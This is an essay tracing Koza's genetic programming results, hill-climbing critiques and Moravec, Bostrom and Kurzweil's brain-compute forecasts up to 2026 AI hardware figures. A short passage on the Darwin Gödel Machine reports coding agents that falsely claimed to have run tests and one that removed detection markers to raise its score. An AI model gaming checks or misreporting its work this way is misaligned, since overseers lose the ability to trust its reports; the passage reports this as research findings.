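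Criterion H was easier to meet. Andre and Astro Teller entered an evolved team in the simulation league of the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer tournament, and it came 17th out of 36. Koza counted this as holding its own. Criterion F is also easy to meet, since an achievement of 1925 may be a student exercise by 1999. The label "human-competitive" thus covers both a result that beat everything people had done and one that equalled the work of a telephone engineer during the First World War. Koza published the criterion for every item on his list, so readers could tell such results apart, but the total alone is a poor guide to how impressive they were.

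### From 14 results to 36

Koza and his colleagues described 14 human-competitive results in their 1999 book *Genetic Programming III*. Koza soon counted 21, and in a longer list from 2010 he dated 26 results to 1999 or earlier, including five by researchers working without him.

Salon reported in August 1999 that John Koza's circuits had infringed 21 patents and duplicated several other inventions in new ways. The figure of 21 is almost certainly wrong, because his list of December 2003, *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, included only 11 infringements. The reporter may have counted human-competitive results of every kind as infringements.

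| Relation to patents | Results by the end of 2003 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infringed an existing patent | 11 | Campbell's ladder filter |
| Did the job of a patented invention without infringing it | 10 | A circuit that converts voltage to current |
| New invention | 2 | Improved rules for adjusting industrial controllers |
| No connection with patents | 13 | Quantum algorithms, soccer programs |

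Most of the old patents came from the age of the telephone and early electronics. Koza wanted to compete with engineers who had modern design software, so he chose six circuits patented in 2000 or 2001 by companies and institutions including IBM and Lucent. In August 2001 he told MIT Technology Review that he had matched two of them, up from none five months earlier. His group matched all six by 2002, in runs of about 80 hours each.

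The two new inventions concerned controllers, which keep a machine or an industrial process at a desired setting. The usual kind reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed at which the error is changing. Engineers weight these three using tuning rules, the best known of which date from 1942. Genetic programming produced better tuning rules and three controllers of a different design that outperformed a standard controller using the older rules. Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter applied for a patent in July 2002 and received it in January 2005. The examiners therefore accepted that the inventions were new and not obvious, though a patent does not show that a factory ever used them.

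The patents deserve more weight than Koza's other evidence of invention, but they are a small part of the total. He claimed criterion D, publication as new science, for only 9 of the 36 results. Most of the others matched something people had already done.

### Did the results grow with computing power?

Koza argued that faster computers led to more and better results, citing the record of the five computer systems his group used between 1987 and 2002.

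| System | Years in use | Speed compared with the first | Human-competitive results | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers (processors made to work in parallel) | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Simple sequences of data, no patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Inventions patented in the 20th century |
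| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits including their physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | The six recent patents |

The controllers came from a run of nearly 29 days on the last machine, where a typical run took three or four days. Koza counted the longer run as a further increase in computing, and described a progression from toy problems to matching old patents, then recent patents, then new inventions. He believed this showed that genetic programming could take advantage of Moore's law.

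The table supports a weaker conclusion. The Parsytec and the Pentium machine each produced 12 results, although the Pentium machine was almost 70 times faster. The Pentium machine took less time and solved what Koza considered harder problems, but it is hard to judge a problem's difficulty from the date its solution was patented. For example, his group evolved parts of an amplifier patented in 1953 before it tackled negative feedback, which Harold Black had patented in 1937.

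Koza's goals and methods changed along with his computers. In his early work, he set out to show that a single method could solve dozens of standard AI exercises, so it is unsurprising that his first machine produced nothing to rival an inventor. The technique of growing circuits from an embryo arrived in 1996, when he was using the Parsytec computer. His article does not compare the same program on the same problems with different amounts of computing time, so it cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of better methods.

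Moore's law was only part of the reason Koza's computers became faster. He assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, which would multiply it by about 1,000 in 15 years. His own increase was nearly 14 times that, largely because he went from a single processor to a thousand. Continuing the trend at the same rate would require buying more machines as well as newer ones.

Koza calculated that an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes after another decade of doubling in computer speed. This is a sound forecast of how long it would take to repeat what he had already done. It is less informative about harder problems, because the number of possible designs grows very quickly with the number of parts.

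### What Koza said about general intelligence

Koza made his broadest claim in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, where he wrote that virtually all problems in AI can be restated as a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming provides a way to carry out the search. If a program with general intelligence is possible, even typing at random could eventually produce it. The claim therefore needs evidence that genetic programming can find such a program in a reasonable time, but Koza's evidence came from much smaller programs.

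Koza's later statements were narrower than the phrase "machine intelligence" in his titles suggests. Koza (1999), in *Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Algorithms*, argued that design is a useful field for testing whether a machine can match people. Koza (2008), in *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming*, claimed routine success only "for problems of automated design". He hoped for an "invention machine", which would be valuable but could still be narrow AI.

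He did think that his work revealed something about intelligence. In the interview with Salon, he argued that an invention needs an illogical step, because the patent office will reject anything that follows logically from what is already known. He concluded that logic is "not the key to invention", and that the randomness of genetic programming supplies what logic lacks. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a problem-solving program must reason by strict deduction, but it does not show that inventors think by random variation. American law requires that an invention not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and random variation is only one of many ways to arrive at something unobvious.

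On 1 April 2000, Koza joined Kurzweil and Moravec on a panel at a Stanford symposium that Douglas Hofstadter organised on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. His participation does not show that he agreed with their predicted dates. He was wary of forecasts in general. Asked in 2001 how soon his programs would invent something new, he told MIT Technology Review that there was "so much bogus stuff in the AI field" from people who announced results before they had them.

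### People chose the parts and the test

For the filter, people chose which components the computer could use and how it could connect them. They also wrote the requirements and supplied a simulator built on decades of knowledge about electricity. A critic could say that people therefore did most of the inventing.

Koza replied that choosing the parts took little expertise. For lens systems, his group adopted the standard table that optical designers use to record each surface's curvature, its distance from the previous surface and the material between them. Nobody had to put in the laws of optics or a designer's rules of thumb. Groups working on antennas, mechanical linkages and quantum circuits had also succeeded with the ordinary notation of their fields. In a 2000 article, Koza described the evolved programs as "non-trivial" and "non-tailored".

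This is a strong reply to the suspicion that he had hidden the answers in the building blocks. Every engineer before Campbell had access to capacitors and inductors, but someone still had to discover the ladder. AM was more open to this suspicion because its notation suited mathematics so well.

The reply gives little support to the claim that general AI was near. The same algorithm could design a filter or a telescope eyepiece, but for each, a person first had to choose the parts, find a simulator and write a fitness test. Each run was as narrow as a chess program. A general intelligence would have to do this preparation itself, including noticing that there was a problem worth solving. Koza's own advice points to the same limit, since he recommended the method for fields in which the objective is clear, an approximate answer is acceptable and good simulators exist.

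### Rediscovery is easier to score than discovery

When Koza's group aimed at a patented circuit, they knew that a solution existed and how well it performed, which an engineer working before the patent did not. One example is Black's negative feedback, which reduces distortion in an amplifier by feeding part of the output back against the input. The idea was so contrary to what engineers believed that his American patent took nine years, and the British patent office treated it like a perpetual motion machine. Koza's group reported that once they had stated Black's problem, genetic programming reached his solution almost without effort. They thought this was because the program had no established beliefs to overcome. But it also had a clear statement of the problem, written by people who knew the answer.

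Koza could point out that the computer had not been given the patented design and usually found a different one. He examined two groups of six patents, one for circuits and one for lens systems. In each group, only one evolved design infringed the patent. The other five either used the inventor's principle in a way that avoided the patent's wording or solved the problem by other means. One would expect this from a real search, since there are many ways to meet a specification and the inventor had found only one.

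Another weakness of the comparison is that almost any success counts in favour of genetic programming. An evolved circuit that infringes the patent matches a human invention, and one that does not is an original way of doing the same job. Only a run that fails to meet the specification would count against the method, and Koza's lists do not include failures. Readers cannot work out how often the method succeeds without knowing how many problems his group tried.

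New inventions were also difficult to recognise. Koza told MIT Technology Review that his programs had probably already produced some without anyone realising it, because an expert would have to look through tens of thousands of surviving designs to find them. The controllers avoided this difficulty because their performance could be measured. The group could set the goal of beating the best existing rules and use the simulator to check whether a design had met it. The controllers show that genetic programming could invent as well as reinvent, provided that a computer could measure the improvement.

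### Hill climbing as a rival

A more technical objection was that evolution might be unnecessary. A hill-climbing program keeps one candidate instead of a population, makes a small change to it and accepts the new version if it is no worse. If hill climbing does as well as genetic programming, crossover between successful parents is not what makes genetic programming work.

Koza's 1992 book showed that genetic programming beat random guessing on a task of designing logic circuits. Lang (1995), in *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem*, found that hill climbing was more efficient still. Lang's program crossed its best formula so far with a new random formula, whereas Koza's would have crossed it with another successful one. Lang suggested that, at least for this task, pieces of good programs might have no special value when transplanted into other programs.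 This challenged the rationale for genetic programming, since crossover is supposed to work by combining good pieces.

Koza wrote a 24-page reply to the criticism, *A Response to the ML-95 paper entitled “Hill climbing beats genetic search”* (1995), and distributed it on 11 July at the conference where Lang's paper appeared.

Juels and Wattenberg, in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, made a similar comparison on another of Koza's problems, the 11-multiplexer. The program receives three address bits and eight data bits, each 0 or 1, and must output the data bit whose number the address bits give in binary. A program's fitness is how many of the 2,048 possible inputs it gets right.

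Koza had bred a population of 4,000 formulas by crossover, without mutation. Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg started from a single input, such as one of the address bits, and repeatedly replaced a random part of the formula. They kept the change unless it lowered the score. The table shows how many runs had found a perfect formula after a given number of fitness tests, for 54 runs of Koza's program and 100 of theirs.

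| Formulas tested | Genetic programming | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | not reported | 61% |
| 40,000 | 28% | 98% |
| 60,000 | 78% | 99% |
| 80,000 | 90% | 100% |

Hill climbing needed about 19,000 tests on average. In another series of 21 runs with a slightly different way of selecting parents, Koza's program had needed about 47,000.

Juels and Wattenberg also partly explained their result by proving that, for formulas of this kind, their climber could never get stuck at a point where every available change made things worse. There is no reason to expect the same of filters, where a useful change to one component may require changes to several others. Neither comparison tested the electrical circuits that Koza's group began to publish the following year, so hill climbing remained a plausible but unproven alternative for circuit design.

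Another experiment in the same paper was more favourable to evolution. The problem was to schedule jobs on ten machines to finish as early as possible, and the best possible schedule takes 930 units of time. An existing genetic algorithm averaged 977, while hill climbing averaged about 966. Juels and Wattenberg then gave a new genetic algorithm their hill climber's way of representing schedules, and it averaged 956. So a population can help, but the representation, which people chose, mattered at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

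This objection weakens Koza's explanation of his results more than the results themselves. An evolved controller that outperforms the standard ones is just as good even if a simpler search could have found it. But some people saw his patents as a sign that artificial evolution would produce minds, as natural evolution had, and their argument depended on his explanation being right. The hill-climbing results suggest that part of his success came from fast computers, a well-chosen set of parts and automatic scoring, which would help almost any search.

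### Evolution inside a seed AI

Yudkowsky had considered breeding a general intelligence and rejected the idea. On 10 September 1998, he argued with Robin Hanson on the Extropians list. Hanson expected AIs to evolve much as people had, because designs that reproduced more would become more common. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that neither reproduces nor mutates at random is not evolving in the biologist's sense.

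He had just added a section on neural networks and evolutionary programming to *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In his design, small evolving processes inside the seed AI would either provide something like intuitions or help it form abstract symbols. They had to be small so that the computer could run a large population of them. He did not propose mutating the whole AI, because he thought people would have enough computing power to build one self-improving AI long before they could run a thousand evolving ones.

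Koza reported that for most of his results, the simulator used most of the computer's time, so the length of a run depends mainly on how long each candidate takes to test. Breeding a thousand candidate minds for 100 generations would require 100,000 tests. If each test took a day, a machine big enough to run one mind at a time would need about 270 years. A day might well be too short to find out whether a mind is good at improving itself, whereas an electrical filter can be tested quickly in a simulator.

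### Prizes for human-competitive results

In 2004 the main conference on evolutionary computing began giving annual awards, the Humies, for results that met Koza's criteria. One of the first winners was an antenna evolved for a NASA space mission. By 2010, Koza knew of 76 human-competitive results from genetic programming, 31 of them connected with patents. Only two of the 31 were new inventions, the same two as in 2003.

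Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*, examined the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013. Genetic programming had produced 22 of them, and other evolutionary methods the rest. Lee Spector and his coauthor Moshe Sipper had together won eight of the awards, and Spector had also been a judge, so they were not neutral about the field, but their counts are still informative. The field had moved away from reinventing old patents. Of the 42 winners, 29 met criterion D, publication as new science, while only 10 met the patent criterion.

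Spector and his colleagues won in 2008 with a result in mathematics. They used genetic programming to find expressions with particular properties in small algebraic systems, which mathematicians had been seeking for decades. Exhaustive search took an enormous amount of time, and a known general construction produced enormously long expressions. According to Kannappan and colleagues, genetic programming beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either time or size. The work then led a mathematician on the team to new theory, which he published separately.

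Practical use grew more slowly than some had hoped. In 1999 Andre told Salon that many more products designed with the help of genetic programming would be on sale within five to ten years. Of the 42 award winners, only three came wholly or partly from industry. The awards go to published work, and companies have less reason to publish than universities, so this count understates commercial use. But it gives no sign that engineers routinely used evolutionary methods.

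### Language models that propose the changes

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps Koza's cycle of variation, testing and selection but uses Google's language model Gemini to make the changes. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve gives Gemini some of the better earlier versions with their scores, and Gemini proposes an edit. The system runs and scores the edited program, then stores it for use in later rounds.

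Mutation in Koza's genetic programming chose new parts at random. Gemini was trained on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics, so many more of its changes produce a program that runs and makes sense. Eurisko's heuristics served a similar purpose, but Lenat and his program had to build them one at a time.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery. It also improved the way Google assigns work to its computers, which recovered about 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. These results easily meet Koza's criteria, and many of them were not previously known.

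DeepMind also made the kind of comparison that Lang's work had shown was needed. When the team removed the evolution, so that Gemini always began from the original program, AlphaEvolve did worse on the problems they tested. It also did worse with only a smaller language model. So both selection among many versions and the knowledge in the model contributed to the results. The old objection about the fitness test still applies, because a person has to write the scoring function and the method works only where a computer can score the answers.

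The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in the same month, applies evolution to programs that write software. It keeps a collection of coding agents, which use a language model to edit code, and has them edit their own code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on a test made from real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start. The language model stayed the same throughout, and only the much smaller program around it evolved. This is closer to the use of evolution that Yudkowsky had recommended than to the breeding of whole AIs, which he considered impractical.

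The researchers also ran into the problem Lenat had with H59, the heuristic that gained a high score by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. Their agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, so the researchers put markers in the records to detect these false claims and scored agents on avoiding them. One agent raised its score by removing the markers.

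## Moore's law and estimates of the brain's computing power

Koza believed that his results had improved because his computers had become faster. Hans Moravec made a similar claim about AI as a whole, that programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. If Moravec was right, anyone who knew how much computing a brain does could use a chart of computer prices to estimate when machines would match it.

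### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started from machine vision, because thirty years of research had shown how much computing different visual tasks needed. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 it could track a complicated grey patch, and at 100 it could follow a road. A robot needed about 1,000 MIPS for a coarse sense of the three-dimensional space around it.

He then looked for a piece of the nervous system that did a comparable job, and chose the retina. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each carries signals about edges and movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program used about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, which leads to the following estimate:

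1. For one image, a million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions.
2. Ten images a second take 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it does the work of about 100 million MIPS.

The method does not depend on any theory of what happens inside a neuron. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the journal's collection of readers' objections and Moravec's replies, Paul Hughes suggested that tiny structures within each cell might also compute. Moravec answered that he had started from what a whole retina achieves, so he had already counted whatever contributes to it, unless the retina did something that nobody yet suspected.

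The third step is much less certain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large. His factor of 100,000 is right only if the retina's volume is about a third of that maximum.

Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, doubted that the retina and brain should be compared by volume. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain between 100 billion and a trillion, so the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might be ten or a hundred times too small, but his figures give the brain 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's total too large.

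Moravec defended scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume on the grounds that two small neurons can evolve as easily as one twice the size, and need the same materials and energy. He admitted that the retina was not typical. Because vision is so important, the retina may have evolved to do more computing for its volume than most brain tissue, in which case his estimate was too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and the rest of the brain, without that constraint, may do more computing in the same space.

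Moravec's total is equivalent to 1,000 instructions a second for each of 100 billion neurons. This is probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. Moravec meant the figure for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Programmers would have to find out what each group does before writing such a program, so the hardware estimate depends on a good deal of progress in software. A programmer without that knowledge could copy the brain neuron by neuron, but would need a much more powerful computer.

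### The check against Kasparov

Moravec thought that computer chess supported his estimate. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same work. This is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a brain, yet Deep Blue had played about as well as Kasparov.

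Moravec closed the gap by supposing that Kasparov could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30. In a chart caption in his book (Moravec 1998, *Agony to ecstasy*), he called an efficiency of 3 percent plausible for Kasparov "but hardly anyone else". This is the number that makes the two sides equal, and a different estimate of the brain's computing power would have required a different number. He did not measure it or derive it from anything known about chess players.

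| Computing power of the brain | Where the figure comes from | Efficiency Kasparov would need to equal Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS | Retina scaled up by number of neurons, low end | 300% |
| 10 million MIPS | Retina scaled up by number of neurons, high end | 30% |
| 100 million MIPS | Moravec | 3% |
| 10 billion MIPS | Sandberg's estimate from signals in the cortex | 0.03% |

Someone who believed the last figure could say that 0.03 percent is plausible too, since human brains did not evolve to play chess. Moravec accepted far lower efficiencies for other tasks. He estimated that a person does general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 100 trillion of his figure for the brain. If the efficiency can be that low for arithmetic, nobody could have said before the match that it should be about 1/30 for chess.

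The check could have exposed an estimate that was too low. If the human brain had a power of only 1 million MIPS, as scaling by neurons suggests, Kasparov would have needed three times the power of his entire brain to equal Deep Blue. The match is therefore slight evidence for scaling by volume instead.

Even this depends on Deep Blue having used its computing power well. If a better program could have played equally well with a tenth of the power, a brain of 1 million MIPS would have been enough. Kasparov thought phone apps could be stronger than Deep Blue, and a phone's processor manages well under 3 million MIPS, which suggests that such a program is possible. The figure of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue is also uncertain. Hsu's estimate of 40,000 instructions per position would put it at about 8 million MIPS and Kasparov's efficiency at 8 percent, which Moravec could have found just as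 plausible.

So the chess match adds little to the calculation from the retina. If Deep Blue was an efficient program, the match rules out some very low estimates of the brain's computing power, but it is compatible with all the higher ones.

### Bostrom's higher estimate

Bostrom took Moravec's figure as his lower limit and calculated an upper limit by multiplying the brain's 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The result is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. If one operation counts as one instruction, his range is 100 million to 100 billion MIPS, the limits he gave in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*.

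He thought the true figure could not be much above the upper limit and might be far below it, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise. Sandberg's estimate, which treats groups of about 100 cortical neurons as single units, falls between the two.

The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 trillion operations a second. Assuming that this speed would double every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach his lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and his upper limit between 2015 and 2024. Moravec used the same lower figure but gave a date about twenty years later, because he was predicting when a $1,000 machine would reach it. He saw no reason why anyone would use a $20 million computer to do what millions of people could already do. Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to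 computers as powerful as the best in the world.

Bostrom treated software as a separate problem, which he hoped neuroscience would solve. Experimenters had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and it became sensitive to visual features. This suggested to him that much of the cortex uses a few general learning rules, which researchers could discover and copy. He estimated that this would take about fifteen years but called the figure "a wild guess", whereas he had based his hardware dates on a measured trend.

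In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second, exceeding Moravec's estimate, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The machine reached this speed within the period he had forecast. The episode shows that human-level AI need not follow as soon as a powerful enough computer exists somewhere. However, IBM had planned the Blue Gene machines for research on protein folding, so the episode is not evidence of what AI researchers would have done with one. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had only meant to outline a case, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

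### Kurzweil and the end of silicon

These forecasts relied on computing power continuing to double for decades. Moore's observation could not support them for that long, because manufacturers cannot keep shrinking transistors indefinitely. Bostrom recounts that in 1965 Moore described the density of circuits on a chip as doubling every year, but that in 1975 he predicted a doubling only every two years.

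Moravec used a chart of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 to estimate that computers doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He also recalled that engineers in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, had warned that this progress would soon end. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop them once they needed them. He expected the same to happen at 0.1 micrometres.

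Kurzweil drew a general law from this kind of history. In *The Singularity*, an interview with the online magazine Edge, he predicted that in about twenty years $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. He described Moore's law as the fifth technology to produce exponential growth in computing. Vacuum tubes were an earlier one, and transistors replaced them when engineers could no longer shrink them. He expected three-dimensional chips to follow flat ones.

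Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next, as computers now help engineers to design new computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) opens with the complaint that people have always expected the future to be much like the present. Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books that Kurzweil expected silicon to reach its limit in about 2020 and another technology to take over "without missing a beat".

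The faster design of computers is a real mechanism and gives some reason to expect growth to continue. But it does not guarantee that a replacement technology will be ready on time, and four earlier changes of technology are a short record on which to base a law. Bostrom was more careful, and thought the trend had little predictive power beyond about 2012, although progress might well continue. His upper hardware dates of 2015 to 2024 were later than the period for which he trusted his own method.

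The date when a high-end desktop computer would match the brain depends heavily on how fast computing power doubles. The table gives this date for each estimate of the brain's computing power, starting from a 1999 machine with 1,000 MIPS.

| Estimate of the brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 100 million MIPS | 2016 | 2024 | 2032 |
| Sandberg, 10 billion MIPS | 2022 | 2034 | 2046 |
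| Kurzweil, 20 billion MIPS | 2023 | 2035 | 2048 |
| Bostrom's upper limit, 100 billion MIPS | 2026 | 2039 | 2052 |

Changing the estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand moves the date when computers match it by 10 to 20 years, while halving the pace of progress moves that date by 16 to 26 years. Critics of Moravec's comparison with the retina were therefore attacking a less important assumption than the one about how fast computing power would grow. Moravec's date of the 2020s did not require computing power to keep doubling every year. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times higher than Moravec's, and his date of 2019 required computing power to double about every ten months for twenty years.

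In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil called computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. His main thesis, he wrote, was that people would learn how to organise that power by examining the brain in microscopic detail, so he did not simply equate speed with intelligence. Searle replied that Kurzweil's book said almost nothing about how the brain works and concentrated on the advantages of better hardware. This was fair as a comment on the evidence, because Kurzweil had a century of data on computing but nothing comparable to show how quickly researchers would understand the brain.

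### Hanson's questions about whose computer matters

Moravec blamed AI's disappointing record on the thirty years in which its programs ran at about 1 MIPS, a period he called the big freeze. Computing became far cheaper in that time, but researchers moved to cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones, going from $10 million computers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Then the power available to each program began to double every year, and reached about 500 MIPS by 1998. He cited programs that read text and recognised speech, and robots that drove across the country, as evidence that the extra power had made a difference.

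Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If it was the largest machine available to anyone, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had used a large one before 1990. Hanson thought some had used Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors.

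Moravec replied that he had tried one in 1992, during a sabbatical at the company that made the Connection Machine. He attempted, in half a dozen ways, to run his robot program on 4,096 processors, but they spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. The workstation on his desk did 20. On dismissing people, he calculated that giving 1 percent of AI laboratories the equipment of all the others would increase their computing power a hundredfold, worth about seven years of progress. But he thought the political reaction would cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the survivors would still be better off.

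Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and worked out a simple model. He assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that a workstation starts at 100 MIPS and that the price of computing halves each year.

| Researchers | Computing power for each, in workstations | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
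| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

In each row, the researchers also have to make all the necessary discoveries by the stated year. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do this, because many discoveries depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". The model therefore gives the earliest date that hardware allows, and he had to judge separately whether the researchers would be ready. Hanson replied that a complete model would need a formula for how quickly research succeeds with a given number of people and amount of computing. He added that if many people could work together without loss, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough.

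Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech recognition because they expected slow computers to limit progress, and had chosen problems where they thought the main obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress could therefore follow hardware closely in Moravec's fields but not elsewhere. Moravec answered that unconscious thought needs stored knowledge as well as computing power, but he did not explain why that knowledge would grow at the same rate as the hardware. When Hanson pressed him, he returned to his view that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

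### Who would write the programs

The commentator Dan Clemmensen took the hardware argument further than Moravec. He guessed that an engineer could add reprogrammable chips to a good desktop computer for less than $6,000 and get Deep Blue's power for tasks other than chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available. He described the rest as "merely" a small matter of programming, and his quotation marks around "merely" suggest he knew the programming would be difficult.

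The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch argued that AI needed both speed and a properly structured program. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences a second its machines would perform, but little had come of it. Chess needed only a fairly simple structure, he wrote, whereas everyday thinking needed ways to represent space, time and a vast amount of common knowledge.

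Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, whereas AI researchers had been working with about a hundred-millionth of the computing power he thought a brain had. This is a good argument that earlier researchers had too little hardware, but it does not show that enough hardware would lead to intelligence. Whales and dolphins, which Bostrom's paper mentions, are a counterexample because they have much bigger cortices than people but no human-level language or abstract understanding.

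Moravec cited evolution as a reason for optimism. By his estimate, natural selection had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, and each small step had been useful in itself. He expected engineers to follow a similar path faster, with sales of commercial robots paying for each improvement, and to study biology's solutions when they got stuck. Evolution shows that a gradual path exists, but it took hundreds of millions of years, and Moravec had no measurement of how many trials engineers would need, so his argument can't be used to predict when the software would arrive.

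### The price of a brain's worth of computing in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and capital costs of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. An H100 can do about a quadrillion (10^15) simple arithmetic operations a second. If each operation counts as one instruction, that is ten times Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS for a brain, so 100 million MIPS costs about $5,000.

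Moravec expected home computers costing about $1,000 to have that much power before 2030. With three years left, computers that powerful cost about five times as much, or two and a half times as much after adjusting for inflation since 1998. That is close for a forecast made 28 years ago.

The conversion favours Moravec, however. AI chips reach full speed only on large amounts of regular arithmetic and are far slower on ordinary programs. Moravec drew the same distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 for anything else. He also found, using the Connection Machine, that a program might gain little from thousands of processors. AI chips are much more useful than that machine was, largely because researchers developed neural networks that suit them.

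Bostrom's hardware dates also proved right. Blue Gene/L passed his lower limit on schedule. By August 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, which is 800 times his upper limit. Kurzweil's forecast was much less accurate, judged by his own estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second in 2019, but that takes about 20 H100s, which cost around $1 million.

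These results support extrapolating the price of computing, at least at Moravec's moderate pace, but they do not confirm anyone's estimate of the brain's computing power. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the total computing power of the world's AI chips, which by Moravec's figure equals that of 150 million human brains. If the computing power he estimated for one brain were all that human-level AI required, a single H100 would have provided ten times as much as needed.

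### More chips and more money

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, it grew by a factor of roughly 6 in 2023. The usual version of Moore's law, doubling every two years, means growth by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

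The two rates measure different things, because You's figure also rises when companies spend more, just as Koza's computing power rose when he bought more processors. Growth that comes from spending lasts only while buyers can keep increasing their budgets.

Moravec did not expect such budgets. When a reader suggested spending $20 million on a human-level machine, he answered that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw a need for it or believed it would pay off. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Moravec did expect commercial investment to exceed any government programme eventually, but he thought household robots would attract it.

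This spending is also relevant to Hanson's first question. At the end of 2025, five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A $1,000 home computer matters little to whoever trains the leading models. Moravec waited for one to reach brain scale, so he estimated when such hardware would be cheap, not when researchers would first use it for AI.

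Sandberg warned in 1998 that MIPS depended heavily on the test and the type of machine. Newer units have the same problem. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Estimates of hardware growth can therefore differ by almost a factor of two depending on which useful work one measures.

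### Algorithms and computing power

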